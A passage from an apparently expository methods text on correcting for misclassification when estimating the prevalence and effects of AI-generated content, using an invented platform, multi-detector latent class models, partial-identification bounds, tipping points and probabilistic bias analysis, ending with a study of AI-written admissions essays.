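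It makes sense to combine these methods, starting with the cheapest and using the next only on posts that remain unclear. Some posts will stay unclear, and on a platform where AI content is rare, even a few can distort the estimate. Suppose the checkers can't classify 2% of the 1,150 posts in the large unflagged group above. That is 23 posts, about twice the 11 misses found there. If all 23 are human-made but the researcher counts them as AI, the corrected gap drops from 10 points to 8.5. Farahat reports the estimate with unclear posts counted each way, which at least makes this visible.

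### When the benchmark is wrong

The correction moves the estimate towards the gap implied by the checkers' verdicts, which may be wrong. Suppose the platform's checkers recognise 75% of AI posts and wrongly call 2% of human posts AI, and that neither error depends on how widely viewers share a post. They are slightly more accurate than the labels, being right about 95.7% of posts rather than 95.1%. But the gap between the posts they call AI and the rest is 7.8 points, so correcting the labels with their verdicts moves the estimate from 8.3 points to 7.8, further from the true gap of 10. Checking ten times as many posts would only narrow the interval around 7.8.

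False positives are again the cause. The checkers call 9,300 posts AI, but 1,800 of these are human-made, twice as many false positives as the labels produced. Checkers who are too quick to call posts AI could therefore harm the estimate more than checkers who miss many AI posts. *Estimating and Correcting for Misclassification Error in Empirical Textual Research* treats human research assistants, like language models, as a source of error that a study has to measure.

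*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) examines this problem in television adverts, where two people often disagree about whether an advert tells a story. Under its assumptions, the corrected estimate is the true effect multiplied by the reliability of the human ratings, which is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the adverts. With a reliability of 0.7, a true effect of 10 would be estimated as 7, however many adverts people rated. In a collection of 10,489 adverts with 14,164 human annotations, uncorrected language-model labels were sometimes closer to the estimated truth than the human ratings were, especially for the features people disagreed about most.

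Farahat's adverts contain a milder example. According to the box employers tick for remote jobs, 12% of the jobs that the model flagged as remote were not. Readers checked these apparent mistakes and found that 86% were remote according to the advert's text, but the employer had not ticked the box. The model's real share of wrong flags was about 5%.

One remedy in *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* is to have a second person rate the same items independently and use the two sets of ratings to estimate how noisy each set is. This requires the two raters' mistakes to be unrelated. Two readers who look for the same signs of AI will accept the same convincing fakes, and their agreement will make the ratings seem more reliable than they are. Pairing a reader with a process record or a creator's statement is safer, since a fake that fools the reader may still have an edit history that consists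 of a single paste.

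## Using several detectors when the truth cannot be checked

Checking a sample of posts works only if someone can establish where they came from, which may be impossible for convincing fakes. Researchers can instead run several imperfect detectors on every post and estimate each one's accuracy from how often they agree, provided that the detectors don't tend to make the same mistakes.

### What agreement reveals

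When two detectors disagree about a post, one of them must be wrong. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested six language models on 120 AI texts, and on average two models gave the same verdict only 48.4% of the time. Even if every shared verdict was correct, the models detected only about 74% of these texts on average. Agreement is harder to interpret because both detectors can be wrong.

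In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several observers without knowing the truth, by assuming that the observers' errors are independent once the true status is known. For AI content, this assumption means that detector B is no more likely to miss an AI post that detector A missed than one that A caught.

Suppose a researcher studying the invented platform has the labels and two detectors. The labels still catch 60% of AI posts, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Detector A catches 80% with a false-positive rate of 1%, and detector B catches 70% with a false-positive rate of 2%. If the errors of all three are independent, the posts divide as follows.

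| Labels | Detector A | Detector B | AI posts | Human posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flag | flag | flag | 3,360 | 0 | 3,360 |
| flag | flag | – | 1,440 | 9 | 1,449 |
| flag | – | flag | 840 | 18 | 858 |
| flag | – | – | 360 | 873 | 1,233 |
| – | flag | flag | 2,240 | 18 | 2,258 |
| – | flag | – | 960 | 873 | 1,833 |
| – | – | flag | 560 | 1,764 | 2,324 |
| – | – | – | 240 | 86,445 | 86,685 |

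The researcher sees only the last column. Its eight numbers must add up to 100,000, so they give seven independent equations. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, three detection rates and three false-positive rates. The method needs at least three detectors because two would give only three equations for five unknowns.

The solution starts with pairs of detectors. The labels and detector A both flag 4.81% of posts. If their flags were unrelated, they would both flag 6.9% × 8.9% = 0.61%. The excess of 4.19 percentage points exists because both respond to AI origin, and it equals:

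excess agreement = p(1 − p)(d₁ − f₁)(d₂ − f₂)

Multiplying the excesses of the two pairs that include the labels and dividing by the excess of the third pair gives p(1 − p)(d − f)², where p is the prevalence, as before, and d and f are the labels' detection and false-positive rates. The share of posts that all three flag then lets the researcher solve for p and the error rates separately, which gives 10% prevalence and the correct rates for each detector. The equations would fit equally well with "AI" and "human" swapped, so the researcher also has to know that at least one detector flags AI posts more often than human ones.

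### When two detectors miss the same posts

Medical researchers use the same approach when no test is certain to be right. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that independence often fails there because tests may measure the same biomarker, or all of them may work less well on mild cases. Two AI detectors may likewise respond to the same stylistic habits, and both may perform poorly on disguised text.

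Suppose that detectors A and B still catch 80% and 70% of AI posts, but 61% of AI posts are caught by both, instead of the 56% expected if their errors were independent. Their misses then have a correlation of 0.27. The seven equations still have an exact solution, so the researcher gets no warning that it is wrong. It puts prevalence at 9.1% and the detection rates of A and B at 87% and 76%. The extra agreement makes the detectors look more accurate than they are, so the method allows for too few missed posts.

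If the labels' errors are independent of the detectors' and only the misses overlap, the estimate is:

estimated prevalence = p / [1 + extra joint detections / ((d₁ − f₁)(d₂ − f₂))]

On the platform, this is 10% / [1 + 0.05 / (0.79 × 0.68)] = 9.1%.

### Why a majority vote keeps the bias

A simpler approach is to count a post as AI content if at least two of the three detectors flag it. If their errors are independent, this vote would catch 79% of the platform's AI posts and wrongly flag only 45 human ones. It would make fewer mistakes than any single detector, but it would still give a prevalence of 7.9% and a sharing gap of 9.7 points instead of 10.

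The majority vote does worse when the detectors miss the same AI posts and viewers share those posts at a different rate from other AI posts. Suppose the sharing rate is 45% for the 1,100 AI posts that A and B both miss and 28.1% for the other AI posts, which keeps the average at 30%. The majority vote then gives a gap of 7.7 points, less than the 8.3 points from the labels alone.

Adding detectors to a majority vote helps little if they make the same mistakes. In a test of 15 language models on legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

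### Egami and Shin's estimator

Egami and Shin relax the Dawid-Skene assumption by requiring errors to be independent only among items that have the same true status and are similar in the outcome, the study's other variables, and measured features such as length, language and writing style. If every detector struggles with short posts, for example, their misses overlap across the platform but may be independent among posts of similar length. The features can include text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style.

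The estimator first uses the pattern of flags to estimate each detector's error rates as a function of those features. One method starts with a guess about how likely each post is to be AI content, calculates the error rates this implies, uses them to update the guesses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. To avoid fitting the rates to chance patterns, the researcher estimates them on one part of the data and applies them to another.

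The next step converts each flag into a number m:

m = (flag − f) / (d − f)

A flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0. With the labels' rates, a labelled post gets 1.68 and an unlabelled one −0.017. These numbers average 1 over all AI posts and 0 over all human ones. For three detectors, the estimator then combines the numbers as follows:

H = m₁m₂ + m₁m₃ + m₂m₃ − 2m₁m₂m₃

With this combination, the estimate stays right in large samples even if the estimated rates for one detector are wrong, and the researcher doesn't need to know which one. For example, if m₂ and m₃ average 1 over the AI posts but a mistake makes m₁ average 1.05, H still averages 1.05 + 1.05 + 1 − 2.10 = 1.

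Finally, H replaces the true status in the regression, so each post counts as H of an AI post and 1 − H of a human one. On the platform, a post that all three flag has an H of 0.27, and a post that only the labels and detector A flag has an H of 2.14. As in design-based supervised learning, only the averages of H are meaningful.

If A and B share misses as above, and the measured features don't explain why, the estimated gap is 9.9 points when viewers share all AI posts equally often. When viewers share the jointly missed posts more often, it is 7.8, about as bad as the majority vote. (This assumes that the researcher estimates the error rates without using the outcome, as Egami and Shin do in their own examples.)

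They recommend choosing detectors that are likely to fail for different reasons, even if they are less accurate. Products from one company can form a single group, and errors within a group may overlap, as long as there are at least three groups. For AI content, the groups might be text classifiers, provenance labels and human readers who can't see the other verdicts. Even these might fail together, since someone who disguises a text to fool readers and classifiers is unlikely to disclose that AI wrote it.

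### What a fourth detector can test

With three detectors, the model has seven equations and seven unknowns, so a perfect fit does not show that the detectors' errors are independent. Four detectors give 15 equations for 9 unknowns. If the errors are independent, one set of error rates should reproduce all the patterns of flags, apart from chance. The researcher can also leave out each detector in turn and compare the four estimates, which should be about the same.

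Researchers could also use the spare equations to model the overlap. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tested models that add terms for pairs of tests whose errors are related. Choosing those terms is difficult because researchers often can't tell whether errors are related, or whether they are related in all groups, as Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*.

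Detectors that fail the test probably share errors, but passing it is only weak evidence that their errors are independent. Suppose that 2,000 of the platform's AI posts went through a humanizer, and that every detector flags them at the same rate as human posts. The patterns of flags would then be the same as on a platform with only 8,000 AI posts. The method would report a prevalence of 8% instead of the true 10%, and it would pass the test with any number of detectors.

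### Results in simulations and on real data

Egami and Shin first tested the method on simulated labels for 12,973 real political adverts. They asked whether Facebook adverts promote a candidate, rather than attack or contrast candidates, more often than television adverts do. They generated the labels with independent errors and a correctly specified error model, so the results show how well the method works when its assumptions hold. The true coefficient was 1.314, and they ran 500 simulations for each number of labels.

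| Method | Number of labels | Average error in the coefficient | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | 0.186 | 1.8% |
| Egami and Shin | 3 | 0.002 | 94.8% |
| Majority vote | 15 | 0.085 | 53.8% |
| Egami and Shin | 15 | 0.002 | 94.6% |

The three labels in the table were very accurate. Language models make more mistakes on adverts that contrast two candidates, which are also rarer. For these adverts, the typical error (the root mean squared error) of estimates from three labels was about 12 times as large as with the true categories, and with five labels it was about three times as large.

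Egami and Shin tested the combined method on real data, where independence was not guaranteed. They used 1,412 online complaints from China to estimate how accusing prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing affects whether a complaint is passed up to higher authorities. Experts found such accusations in 5.5% of the complaints, and their labels gave a coefficient of −1.04. Labels from three language models, used one at a time, gave estimates between −1.87 and −0.39. The combined method gave −0.84 without any expert labels, while design-based supervised learning with 500 expert labels gave −1.28.

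When the team resampled the complaints, the combined method's intervals contained the expert-based coefficient 86% of the time, compared with 15% to 57% for the single models and 98% for design-based supervised learning. The combined method did much better than the single models but fell short of the intended 95%. Shared errors may be one reason, because two of the three labels came from models in the same family, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

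### Adding checked posts

A researcher with even a small random sample of checked posts can directly test whether two detectors' misses are independent by comparing which AI posts each one missed. The 200 or so AI posts in a sample of 2,000 are enough to notice a correlation of 0.27 between the misses, but probably not one of 0.1.

The checked posts can also correct the estimate, as in design-based supervised learning but with H in place of the label. This removes the bias even if the detectors share errors, because the checked posts include posts that every detector missed. The researcher can also give H less weight so that a poor set of detectors doesn't widen the interval.

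### How much AI detectors' errors overlap

Visokay and colleagues measured the overlap between Open Pangram and Binoculars, the two detectors in their web-wide study, and between Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 4. On 1.77 million pages from before 2022 that contained English, Open Pangram and Binoculars flagged 5,278 of the same pages, compared with 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their false positives was −0.002.

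Their misses did overlap. The table shows the correlations on benchmark texts that AI wrote or helped to write.

| Benchmark texts | Number | Open Pangram and Binoculars | Open Pangram and Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written English, from many generators | 2,891 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| AI-written English, from a multilingual benchmark | 400 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| English essays and scientific texts that people wrote with AI | 258 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
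| AI-written, in eight other languages | 2,782 | not reported | 0.35 |

The two Pangram products' errors overlapped more than the first pair's in both sets where that pair had correlations of 0.18 and 0.27. On the largest English set, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram missed but only 4% of those Open Pangram caught. The products come from the same developer and may share training data, so the team left Pangram 4 out of its prevalence model. Text length doesn't explain the overlap, since the correlations barely changed among texts of similar length. Another possible explanation is that some generators are harder to detect. *LLMTrace* (2025) compared how well two differently built detectors did on text from each generator and found a rank correlation of 0.40.

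When detectors miss the same AI content, they underestimate prevalence. If detectors A and B on the invented platform had a correlation of 0.18, the three-detector method would estimate 9.4% instead of 10%. At 0.48 it would estimate 8.6%, and at 0.56, 8.4%. The web-wide estimate of 23.6% should also be too low, though by an unknown amount. Visokay and colleagues expect the bias to be small because most of their information comes from Open Pangram, and they also take detection rates from benchmarks instead of relying only on agreement between detectors.

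Shared false positives push the estimate up, and the relative error is largest when AI content is rare. If the false positives of A and B had a correlation of 0.27, the method would estimate 10.6% when the true prevalence is 10%, and 1.7% when it is 1%. The near-zero correlation on old pages is therefore reassuring, but some people may since have picked up chatbots' phrases, which could lead both detectors to flag the same human texts.

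The benchmarks probably understate how often detectors miss the same texts wherever people disguise AI text. Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 95% of the humanized abstracts in Karr and colleagues' test. If 20% of the platform's AI posts were humanized, and two detectors each caught 3% of those and 97% of the rest, their misses would have a correlation of 0.83. With the labels as the third detector, the estimated prevalence would be 8.1%. Because language models share training data and methods, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) drops the independence assumption and gives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

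## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for errors that cannot be measured

The corrections described so far require error rates that fit the data, a sample whose true status someone can establish, or detectors that fail independently. Without any of these, a researcher can't estimate a single value for the effect, but can still find the range of values that fit the data and the assumptions they are prepared to state. Textbooks such as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) call a quantity partially identified when the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it. Collecting more posts with the same labels doesn't narrow such a range to a single value.

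Manski (2003) observes in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that "data alone do not suffice", because every inference also rests on assumptions. This suggests starting with assumptions that almost nobody would dispute, seeing how wide a range of estimates they allow, and then adding stronger assumptions to see how much each narrows the range.

### If the errors have nothing to do with sharing

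On the invented platform, viewers share 28.7% of the time when a post has a label and 20.4% when it doesn't, a gap of 8.3 points. Suppose the researcher knows only that labels are better than chance and that their errors are unrelated to sharing. Random errors shrink a gap, so the true one is at least 8.3 points. The upper limit comes from Bollinger (1996), in *Bounding mean regressions when a binary regressor is mismeasured*, and uses the fact that AI status can't explain more of the variation in sharing than there is. Write b for the observed gap, q for the labelled share and r for the variance of sharing divided by its covariance with the label. For a positive gap, the limit is the larger of:

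bq + r(1 − q) and b(1 − q) + rq

With a standard deviation of 20 points between posts, r is about 750 and Bollinger's limit is about 700 points. Sharing rates can't differ by more than 100 points, so the limit is useless here. It is tight only when the labels explain much of the variation in sharing, and these explain only about 1%.

Some knowledge of the error rates helps much more. The correction for random errors can be rearranged so that the false-positive rate f and the detection rate d appear in separate terms:

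true gap = b × q(1 − q) × [1/(q − f) + 1/(d − q)]

On the platform, the f term contributes 9 of the 10 points and the d term contributes 1. If the false-positive rate is between 0% and 2% and the detection rate is between 33% and 100%, the true gap lies between 8.3 and 12.9 points. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) uses a similar sensitivity parameter for studies that compare changes over time. Its bounds widen as the assumed amount of misclassification grows and equal the ordinary estimate when that amount is zero.

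### If the errors may depend on sharing

The range above is wrong if labels miss popular AI posts more often than unpopular ones. The classic treatment of errors that may take any form is by Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*. They assume only that a known share λ of the records, at most, doesn't belong to the group of interest. If Q is the observed rate in the whole group, the rate among the records that do belong lies between:

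(Q − λ) / (1 − λ) and Q / (1 − λ)

Viewers shared the 6,900 labelled posts 1,980,000 times. The 900 human posts among them had 1,000 viewers each, so they received between 0 and 900,000 of these shares. That leaves 1,080,000 to 1,980,000 shares for the 6,000 AI posts, a sharing rate between 18% and 33%. The formula gives the same result with λ = 13%. The same reasoning gives a sharing rate between 16.9% and 21.3% for the 89,100 unlabelled human posts.

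Such bounds can also become uninformative at one end or both, because a sharing rate can't be below 0% or above 100%. Horowitz and Manski call the largest λ that keeps both bounds off those limits the identification breakdown point. For a rate Q, it is the smaller of Q and 1 − Q. If AI content were only 1% of posts, viewers would share the labelled posts 23.8% of the time, but 62% of those posts would be human-made, far above the breakdown point of 23.8%. The bounds on the sharing rate of labelled AI posts would then run from 0% to 63%, so only the upper bound would be informative.

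Caught AI posts can stand in for all AI posts only if errors are unrelated to the outcome, an assumption that Horowitz and Manski call contaminated sampling. Without it, the 4,000 missed posts have to enter the calculation with a sharing rate of their own. Let M be the sharing rate of missed AI posts, C that of caught ones and H that of human posts, all as fractions of 1. If the false positives behave like other human posts, the data give two equations:

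unlabelled posts: 4,000M + 89,100H = 19,020

labelled posts: 6,000C + 900H = 1,980

There are three unknowns, so the researcher can choose any M and solve for the rest:

H = 0.2135 − 0.0449M

C = 0.2980 + 0.0067M

effect = (6,000C + 4,000M) / 10,000 − H = −0.035 + 0.449M

The effect is −3.5 points if nobody shared the missed posts (M = 0) and +41.4 points if every viewer shared them (M = 1). Every effect in between fits the data equally well.

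| Missed AI posts | Caught AI posts | Human posts | Missed minus caught | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8% | 21.3% | −29.8 | −3.5 |
| 7.7% | 29.9% | 21.0% | −22.1 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 29.9% | 20.4% | −9.9 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 40% | 30.1% | 19.6% | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| 50% | 30.1% | 19.1% | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| 100% | 30.5% | 16.9% | 69.5 | 41.4 |

The range extends much further up than down because a sharing rate of 30% has more room above it than below it.

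The range widens to between −11.3 and +43.1 points if the 900 false positives may also have any sharing rate. It can narrow if the researcher uses the observed sharing rates of the 93,100 unlabelled posts, which include the missed posts. The missed posts can't have a higher average sharing rate than the 4,000 most shared unlabelled posts. If those average 70%, the upper end falls from 41.4 to 28.0 points. Horowitz and Manski's bounds on averages cut off the top or bottom of the observed distribution in the same way.

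Posts that the platform deleted before anyone collected them raise a similar problem. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) reproduces a formula for missing or unusable outcomes, in which the width of the range is the sum of the two groups' missing shares. If the platform had removed 8% of AI posts and 1% of human ones, the gap would lie between 6.8 and 15.8 points even with perfect labels.

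None of these ranges accounts for differences between AI and human posts that have nothing to do with AI. Without assuming that the two groups would otherwise have been equally popular, the average effect over all posts could be anything from −25 to +75 points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that such bounds often include zero, and that the statistician William Cochran tried the same idea on missing survey answers in 1953 and abandoned it as too conservative. One could rule out negative effects by assuming that AI never makes a post less popular, but most of these studies set out to test whether that is true.

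### The tipping point

A researcher may care less about the whole range than about one claim, for example that viewers share AI posts more than human ones. The useful number is then how large the unmeasured error would have to be to make the claim false. Let δ be the sharing rate of missed AI posts minus that of caught ones, in percentage points. Putting δ into the equations above gives, for this platform:

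effect ≈ 10 + 0.45δ

The factor of 0.45 is d(1 − d)/(d − q), or 0.24/0.531. The effect reaches zero when δ is about −22, which would require viewers to share missed AI posts 7.7% of the time, roughly a quarter as often as caught ones and well under half as often as human posts. That seems unlikely, so the claim that viewers share AI posts more is fairly safe. The estimate of about 10 points is less secure, because a δ of −10 or 10 would change it to 5.5 or 14.5.

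If the missed posts are the popular ones, as in the usual worry about viral clips that lose their provenance signals, δ is positive and the true effect is larger than the corrected estimate, so the first claim still holds. Missed posts that do badly, such as mass-produced videos from accounts that never disclose anything, could undermine it.

Epidemiologists have used this reasoning since the 1950s. *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis* (Lash, Fox and colleagues, 2014) points to the debate over whether a genetic factor might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues showed that confounding alone could explain the association between smoking and lung cancer only if it involved associations at least as large. Economists reached the idea by a different route. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits Jörg Stoye with noticing that a breakdown point can be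 defined for any claim. Horowitz and Manski had defined it only for the claim that a quantity isn't at one of its logical limits.

A tipping point also depends on the other assumptions. The platform's tipping point is −19 points at a false-positive rate of 0% and −26 at 2%. If the detection rate is 33% instead of 60%, it is −13. A study can plot the tipping points under different assumptions as a line, called a breakdown frontier. Lash and colleagues, who call tipping-point analysis target adjustment, caution that it gives no plausible range for the effect and is hard to judge when several biases could combine to explain a result. They also warn that knowing which values would overturn their finding can affect how plausible researchers think those values are.

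### Detectors whose errors overlap in unknown ways

Worst-case reasoning also applies to several detectors. According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, verdicts alone don't narrow the possible range of prevalence, however many detectors there are, because detectors that flag AI and human content equally often could produce the same verdicts. Assuming that detectors flag AI content at least as often as human content doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal. Outside evidence that a detector has a certain minimum accuracy does help.

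Suppose that a detector catches at least a share a of AI content and wrongly flags at most a share f of human content. If it flags a share w of all items, then prevalence p satisfies:

(w − f) / (1 − f) ≤ p ≤ w / a

The upper limit holds because the detector flags at least a × p of all items. The lower limit holds because, even if the detector caught every AI item, it would flag at most p + f(1 − p). With a detection rate of at least 50% and a false-positive rate of at most 2%, the platform's labels put prevalence between 5.0% and 13.8%. Detector A from the earlier example flags 8.9% of posts. If it catches at least 75% of AI posts and wrongly flags at most 1.5% of human ones, prevalence is between 7.5% and 11.9%. True prevalence has to lie in both ranges, and detector A's range is entirely inside the platform's, so the combined range is 7.5% to 11.9%. The bounds hold whether or not the detectors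 miss the same posts.

The method can also use agreement among detectors. If at least 95% of the posts that all three detectors flag are AI content, and at least 99% of the posts that none of them flags are human, the prevalence of AI content on the platform is between 3.2% and 14.2%.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer tested the approach with three language models as labellers, on 1,000 texts that experts had rated for toxicity, 65% of them toxic. GPT-4 correctly labelled 79.5% of the toxic texts, and Claude-2 only 34.5%.

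| What the researcher uses | Range for the toxic share |
|---|---|
| Each model's verdicts, with measured accuracy | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| Each model's verdicts, with cautious accuracy | 46.8% to 74.4% |
| Only the number of models that flagged each text | 34.8% to 73.1% |

The cautious version replaced every accuracy figure with the lower end of its confidence interval, set so that all six figures hold at once with 95% probability. This widened the range only slightly. Discarding the record of which model gave which verdict nearly doubled the width, and in a larger set of 28,194 texts, where only the vote counts were available, the range was 55.4% to 100%. Anyone running several detectors should therefore save every verdict, not just the total.

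The same outside evidence gives a range for an effect. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer allow selective errors by letting the chance that an item is positive vary freely with the outcome among items with the same verdicts. They then search for the smallest and largest effects consistent with the accuracy limits. The range narrows if researchers measure accuracy separately for each kind of item, such as short and long posts. Egami and Shin instead get a single estimate by assuming independent errors among similar items.

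A post that a person wrote and a chatbot improved may be AI content under one reasonable cut-off and human-made under another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) proposes ambiguity-aware bounds, which cover the results from every defensible classification of the unclear texts. Suppose 2,000 of the platform's AI posts are unclear in this way and viewers share them 24% of the time. The estimated effect is 10 points if they all count as AI content and 11.4 if they all count as human-made. The full range is wider because it also includes classifications that split these posts between the two categories.

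### Drawing the error rates at random

Bounds treat every value within the limits alike, although a researcher may think that some are much likelier than others. Probabilistic bias analysis includes that judgement. The researcher gives each unknown error rate a distribution, draws a value from each, corrects the estimate with those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the corrected estimates shows how uncertain the effect is. The platform's correction, now with selective misses, is:

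effect = b × q(1 − q) × [1/(q − f) + 1/(d − q)] + δ × d(1 − d)/(d − q)

One draw might have a detection rate of 50%, a false-positive rate of 1.5% and a δ of −4, which gives 9.8 + 1.2 − 2.3 = 8.7 points. In the table, each unknown has a triangular distribution, which peaks in the middle and falls in a straight line to zero at both ends. Every row includes sampling error for 100,000 posts.

| What the researcher treats as uncertain | Middle 95% of corrected effects |
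|---|---|
| Nothing but sampling | 9.4 to 10.6 |
| Also the detection rate (40% to 80%) and false-positive rate (0% to 2%) | 8.8 to 11.6 |
| Also δ (−10 to 10) | about 6 to 14 |

Almost all the added uncertainty comes from δ, the one quantity that no audit of labels has measured well. If the researcher centred δ on −10 instead, with the same spread, the middle estimate would fall from 10 to about 5.5. The spread doesn't correct for a badly chosen centre, so Lash and colleagues advise repeating the analysis with different distributions.

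Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, caution that such an interval, which they call a simulation interval, need not contain the true effect with 95% probability. A Bayesian interval can be interpreted that way if its model and prior distributions are right.

Draws with a false-positive rate above 6.9% are impossible, because they would produce more flags than the platform has, and the formula would then imply a negative number of AI posts. A rate just below the limit is nearly as bad, since 6.5% gives an effect of 134 points. Lash and colleagues say that discarding a few impossible draws does little harm, but that researchers should report how many there were and work out why they occurred, because a large number suggests that the distributions or the data are wrong.

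Draws also shouldn't be independent when the underlying quantities are linked. A study might model selective errors by drawing one detection rate for popular AI posts and another for the rest. The same software labels both groups, so when it reads metadata badly, both rates fall. Drawing the rates separately would produce many pairs, such as 80% and 40%, that hardly ever occur. If the study also corrects for other biases, Lash and colleagues recommend correcting them in the reverse of the order in which they arose. This usually means correcting the labels before adjusting for how creators choose which posts to make with AI.

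Health researchers face almost the same problem when a diagnosis code misses people who were exposed. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* compared patients with a recorded stress diagnosis to others, some of whom had surely been stressed without a doctor recording it. It assumed no false positives, let undocumented stress make up 5% to 35% of the comparison group's follow-up time, and ran 20,000 draws for each disease. It also calculated how much undocumented stress would be needed for the results to fit true hazard ratios of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. A study of people who have seen labelled deepfakes could use both methods to account for people in its comparison group who saw only unlabelled ones. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* ran its analysis under three scenarios, one with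 errors unrelated to health and two with errors related to health, to show how much the results depend on that assumption.

Sensitivity analysis can show that a result is much less certain than it first appeared. More than a dozen studies had linked magnetic fields in homes to childhood leukaemia, and pooling them put the relative risk between 1.3 and 2.3. Lash and colleagues report that after a probabilistic bias analysis the interval could easily include no effect, as well as effects too large to fit disease statistics. Few researchers run such checks. In a review cited by Gerlach-Wood and colleagues, 44% of 565 medical studies mentioned measurement error, and only 7% of the studies that mentioned it investigated or corrected for it.

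### A scenario with more unmarked content

Nobody knows how much of a feed comes from open-weight models that leave no mark, but a researcher can still work out how the estimates would change if this share grew. On the invented platform, tools mark 80% of AI posts. In the table, that figure falls while everything else stays the same, including the 18% disclosure rate among otherwise unlabelled AI posts, the 1% false-positive rate, the 10% prevalence and the 10-point effect.

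| AI posts with a mark | Detection rate | Prevalence if corrected with the old 60% | Observed gap (points) | δ at which the effect is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 10.0% | 8.3 | −22 |
| 60% | 49% | 8.2% | 7.9 | −17 |
| 40% | 39% | 6.4% | 7.5 | −14 |
| 20% | 28% | 4.7% | 6.9 | −12 |
| 0% | 18% | 2.9% | 5.8 | −10 |

Someone who kept using the old detection rate would report that AI content was disappearing. The observed gap declines more slowly, because false positives caused most of its bias and there are no more of them than before. The last column changes more than the gap. Missed posts would have to do 22 points worse than caught ones to cancel the effect when 80% of AI posts are marked, but only 10 points worse when none are. People who choose an unmarked model to deceive others probably make different posts from everyone else, so a large δ also becomes more likely as their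 share grows.

If the scenario also includes AI content doubling to 20% of posts, with all the additional posts unmarked, the labelled share rises from 6.9% to 8.6%. Correcting that share with the old rate gives a prevalence of 12.9%, which misses most of the increase.

### Where the limits come from

People can get the conclusion they want by choosing the limits. For example, an effect might hold if they assume that missed posts differ from caught ones by no more than 10 points, but disappear if they allow a difference of 30. Asking experts to set the limits doesn't necessarily help. Lash and colleagues describe experts as prone to overconfidence and wishful thinking, and inclined to overrate studies that agree with them.

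Limits on the error rates are easiest to defend when they come from measurements. In the audits by Rijsbosch and colleagues, labels appeared on 33% of deepfakes from risk-related searches, 61% of test uploads, and 0% to 1.5% of posts that people probably made. If errors are unrelated to sharing, these rates imply that the platform's effect is between 8.7 and 11.9 points. But the samples were small, and the 95% confidence intervals allow a detection rate as low as 20% and a false-positive rate as high as 3.6%. Using the ends of those intervals widens the range to between 8.5 and about 20 points. Most of the extra width is due to the false-positive rate, so auditors should upload many human-made files.

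No audit provides a similar limit for δ. AI Forensics found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. That result alone doesn't limit δ, but the confidence interval of the difference would, at least for TikTok and for AI posts that coders can recognise. A validation subsample would measure δ directly on the posts under study, and even one too small for a good correction could rule out extreme values.

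It also helps to set the limits before seeing the results. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer ask researchers to choose the patterns of agreement they will rely on before examining the unlabelled data, or to adjust for having searched through many. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues publish a new measure only if the language model's verdicts differ from those of human reviewers by less than a tolerance set for that policy. Researchers studying AI content could write a publicly dated plan that lists their ranges, the audits they come from and the claim they will test. When a later audit changes the ranges, as Indicator's second test would have done within five months, Lash and colleagues would have the researcher document and explain the change.

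Publishing the full table of results, not just the rows that favour the conclusion, makes the choice of limits matter less. A reader who thinks missed AI posts do 15 points worse than caught ones can look up the platform's effect under that assumption (3.2 points) and argue about whether 15 is the right figure.

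## What published effect studies support

Unlike on the invented platform, error rates in real studies are seldom known. Most researchers who study the effects of AI content choose one detector, or one group of people who flag AI posts, and treat its labels as correct. They can usually measure false positives on material from before ChatGPT, but they almost never know how many AI items they miss. A finding holds up only if these unmeasured errors could not have produced it. Some findings avoid the problem because they don't depend on classifying each item.

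### Admissions essays

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel analysed 7,462 applications submitted between 2020 and 2025 to a US master's programme in public policy. Each application included at least five essays. Since 2023, applicants have had to sign a statement that they did not use generative AI. The team counted an essay as AI content if GPTZero classified it as "AI written" with high confidence, meaning that a model probably produced most of the text.

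By this measure, 56% of the 2025 applicants submitted at least one AI essay. False positives can't explain that share, because GPTZero flagged only 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants in the years before ChatGPT. The estimate depends more on the detector and cut-off, ranging from 46% with Pangram's "AI" verdict to 76% with GPTZero's loosest setting, which also counts mixed and low-confidence verdicts.

The programme admitted applicants with flagged essays less often. The table shows the change in the chance of admission per flagged essay, in percentage points, for the 2023 and 2024 cycles. (The programme changed its process after seeing early results, so the team left out admission decisions from 2025.)

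| | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −7.7 | −8.3 |
| Adjusted for about 400 applicant characteristics | −1.5 | −1.6 |
| Also adjusted for essay quality | −2.6 | −2.2 |

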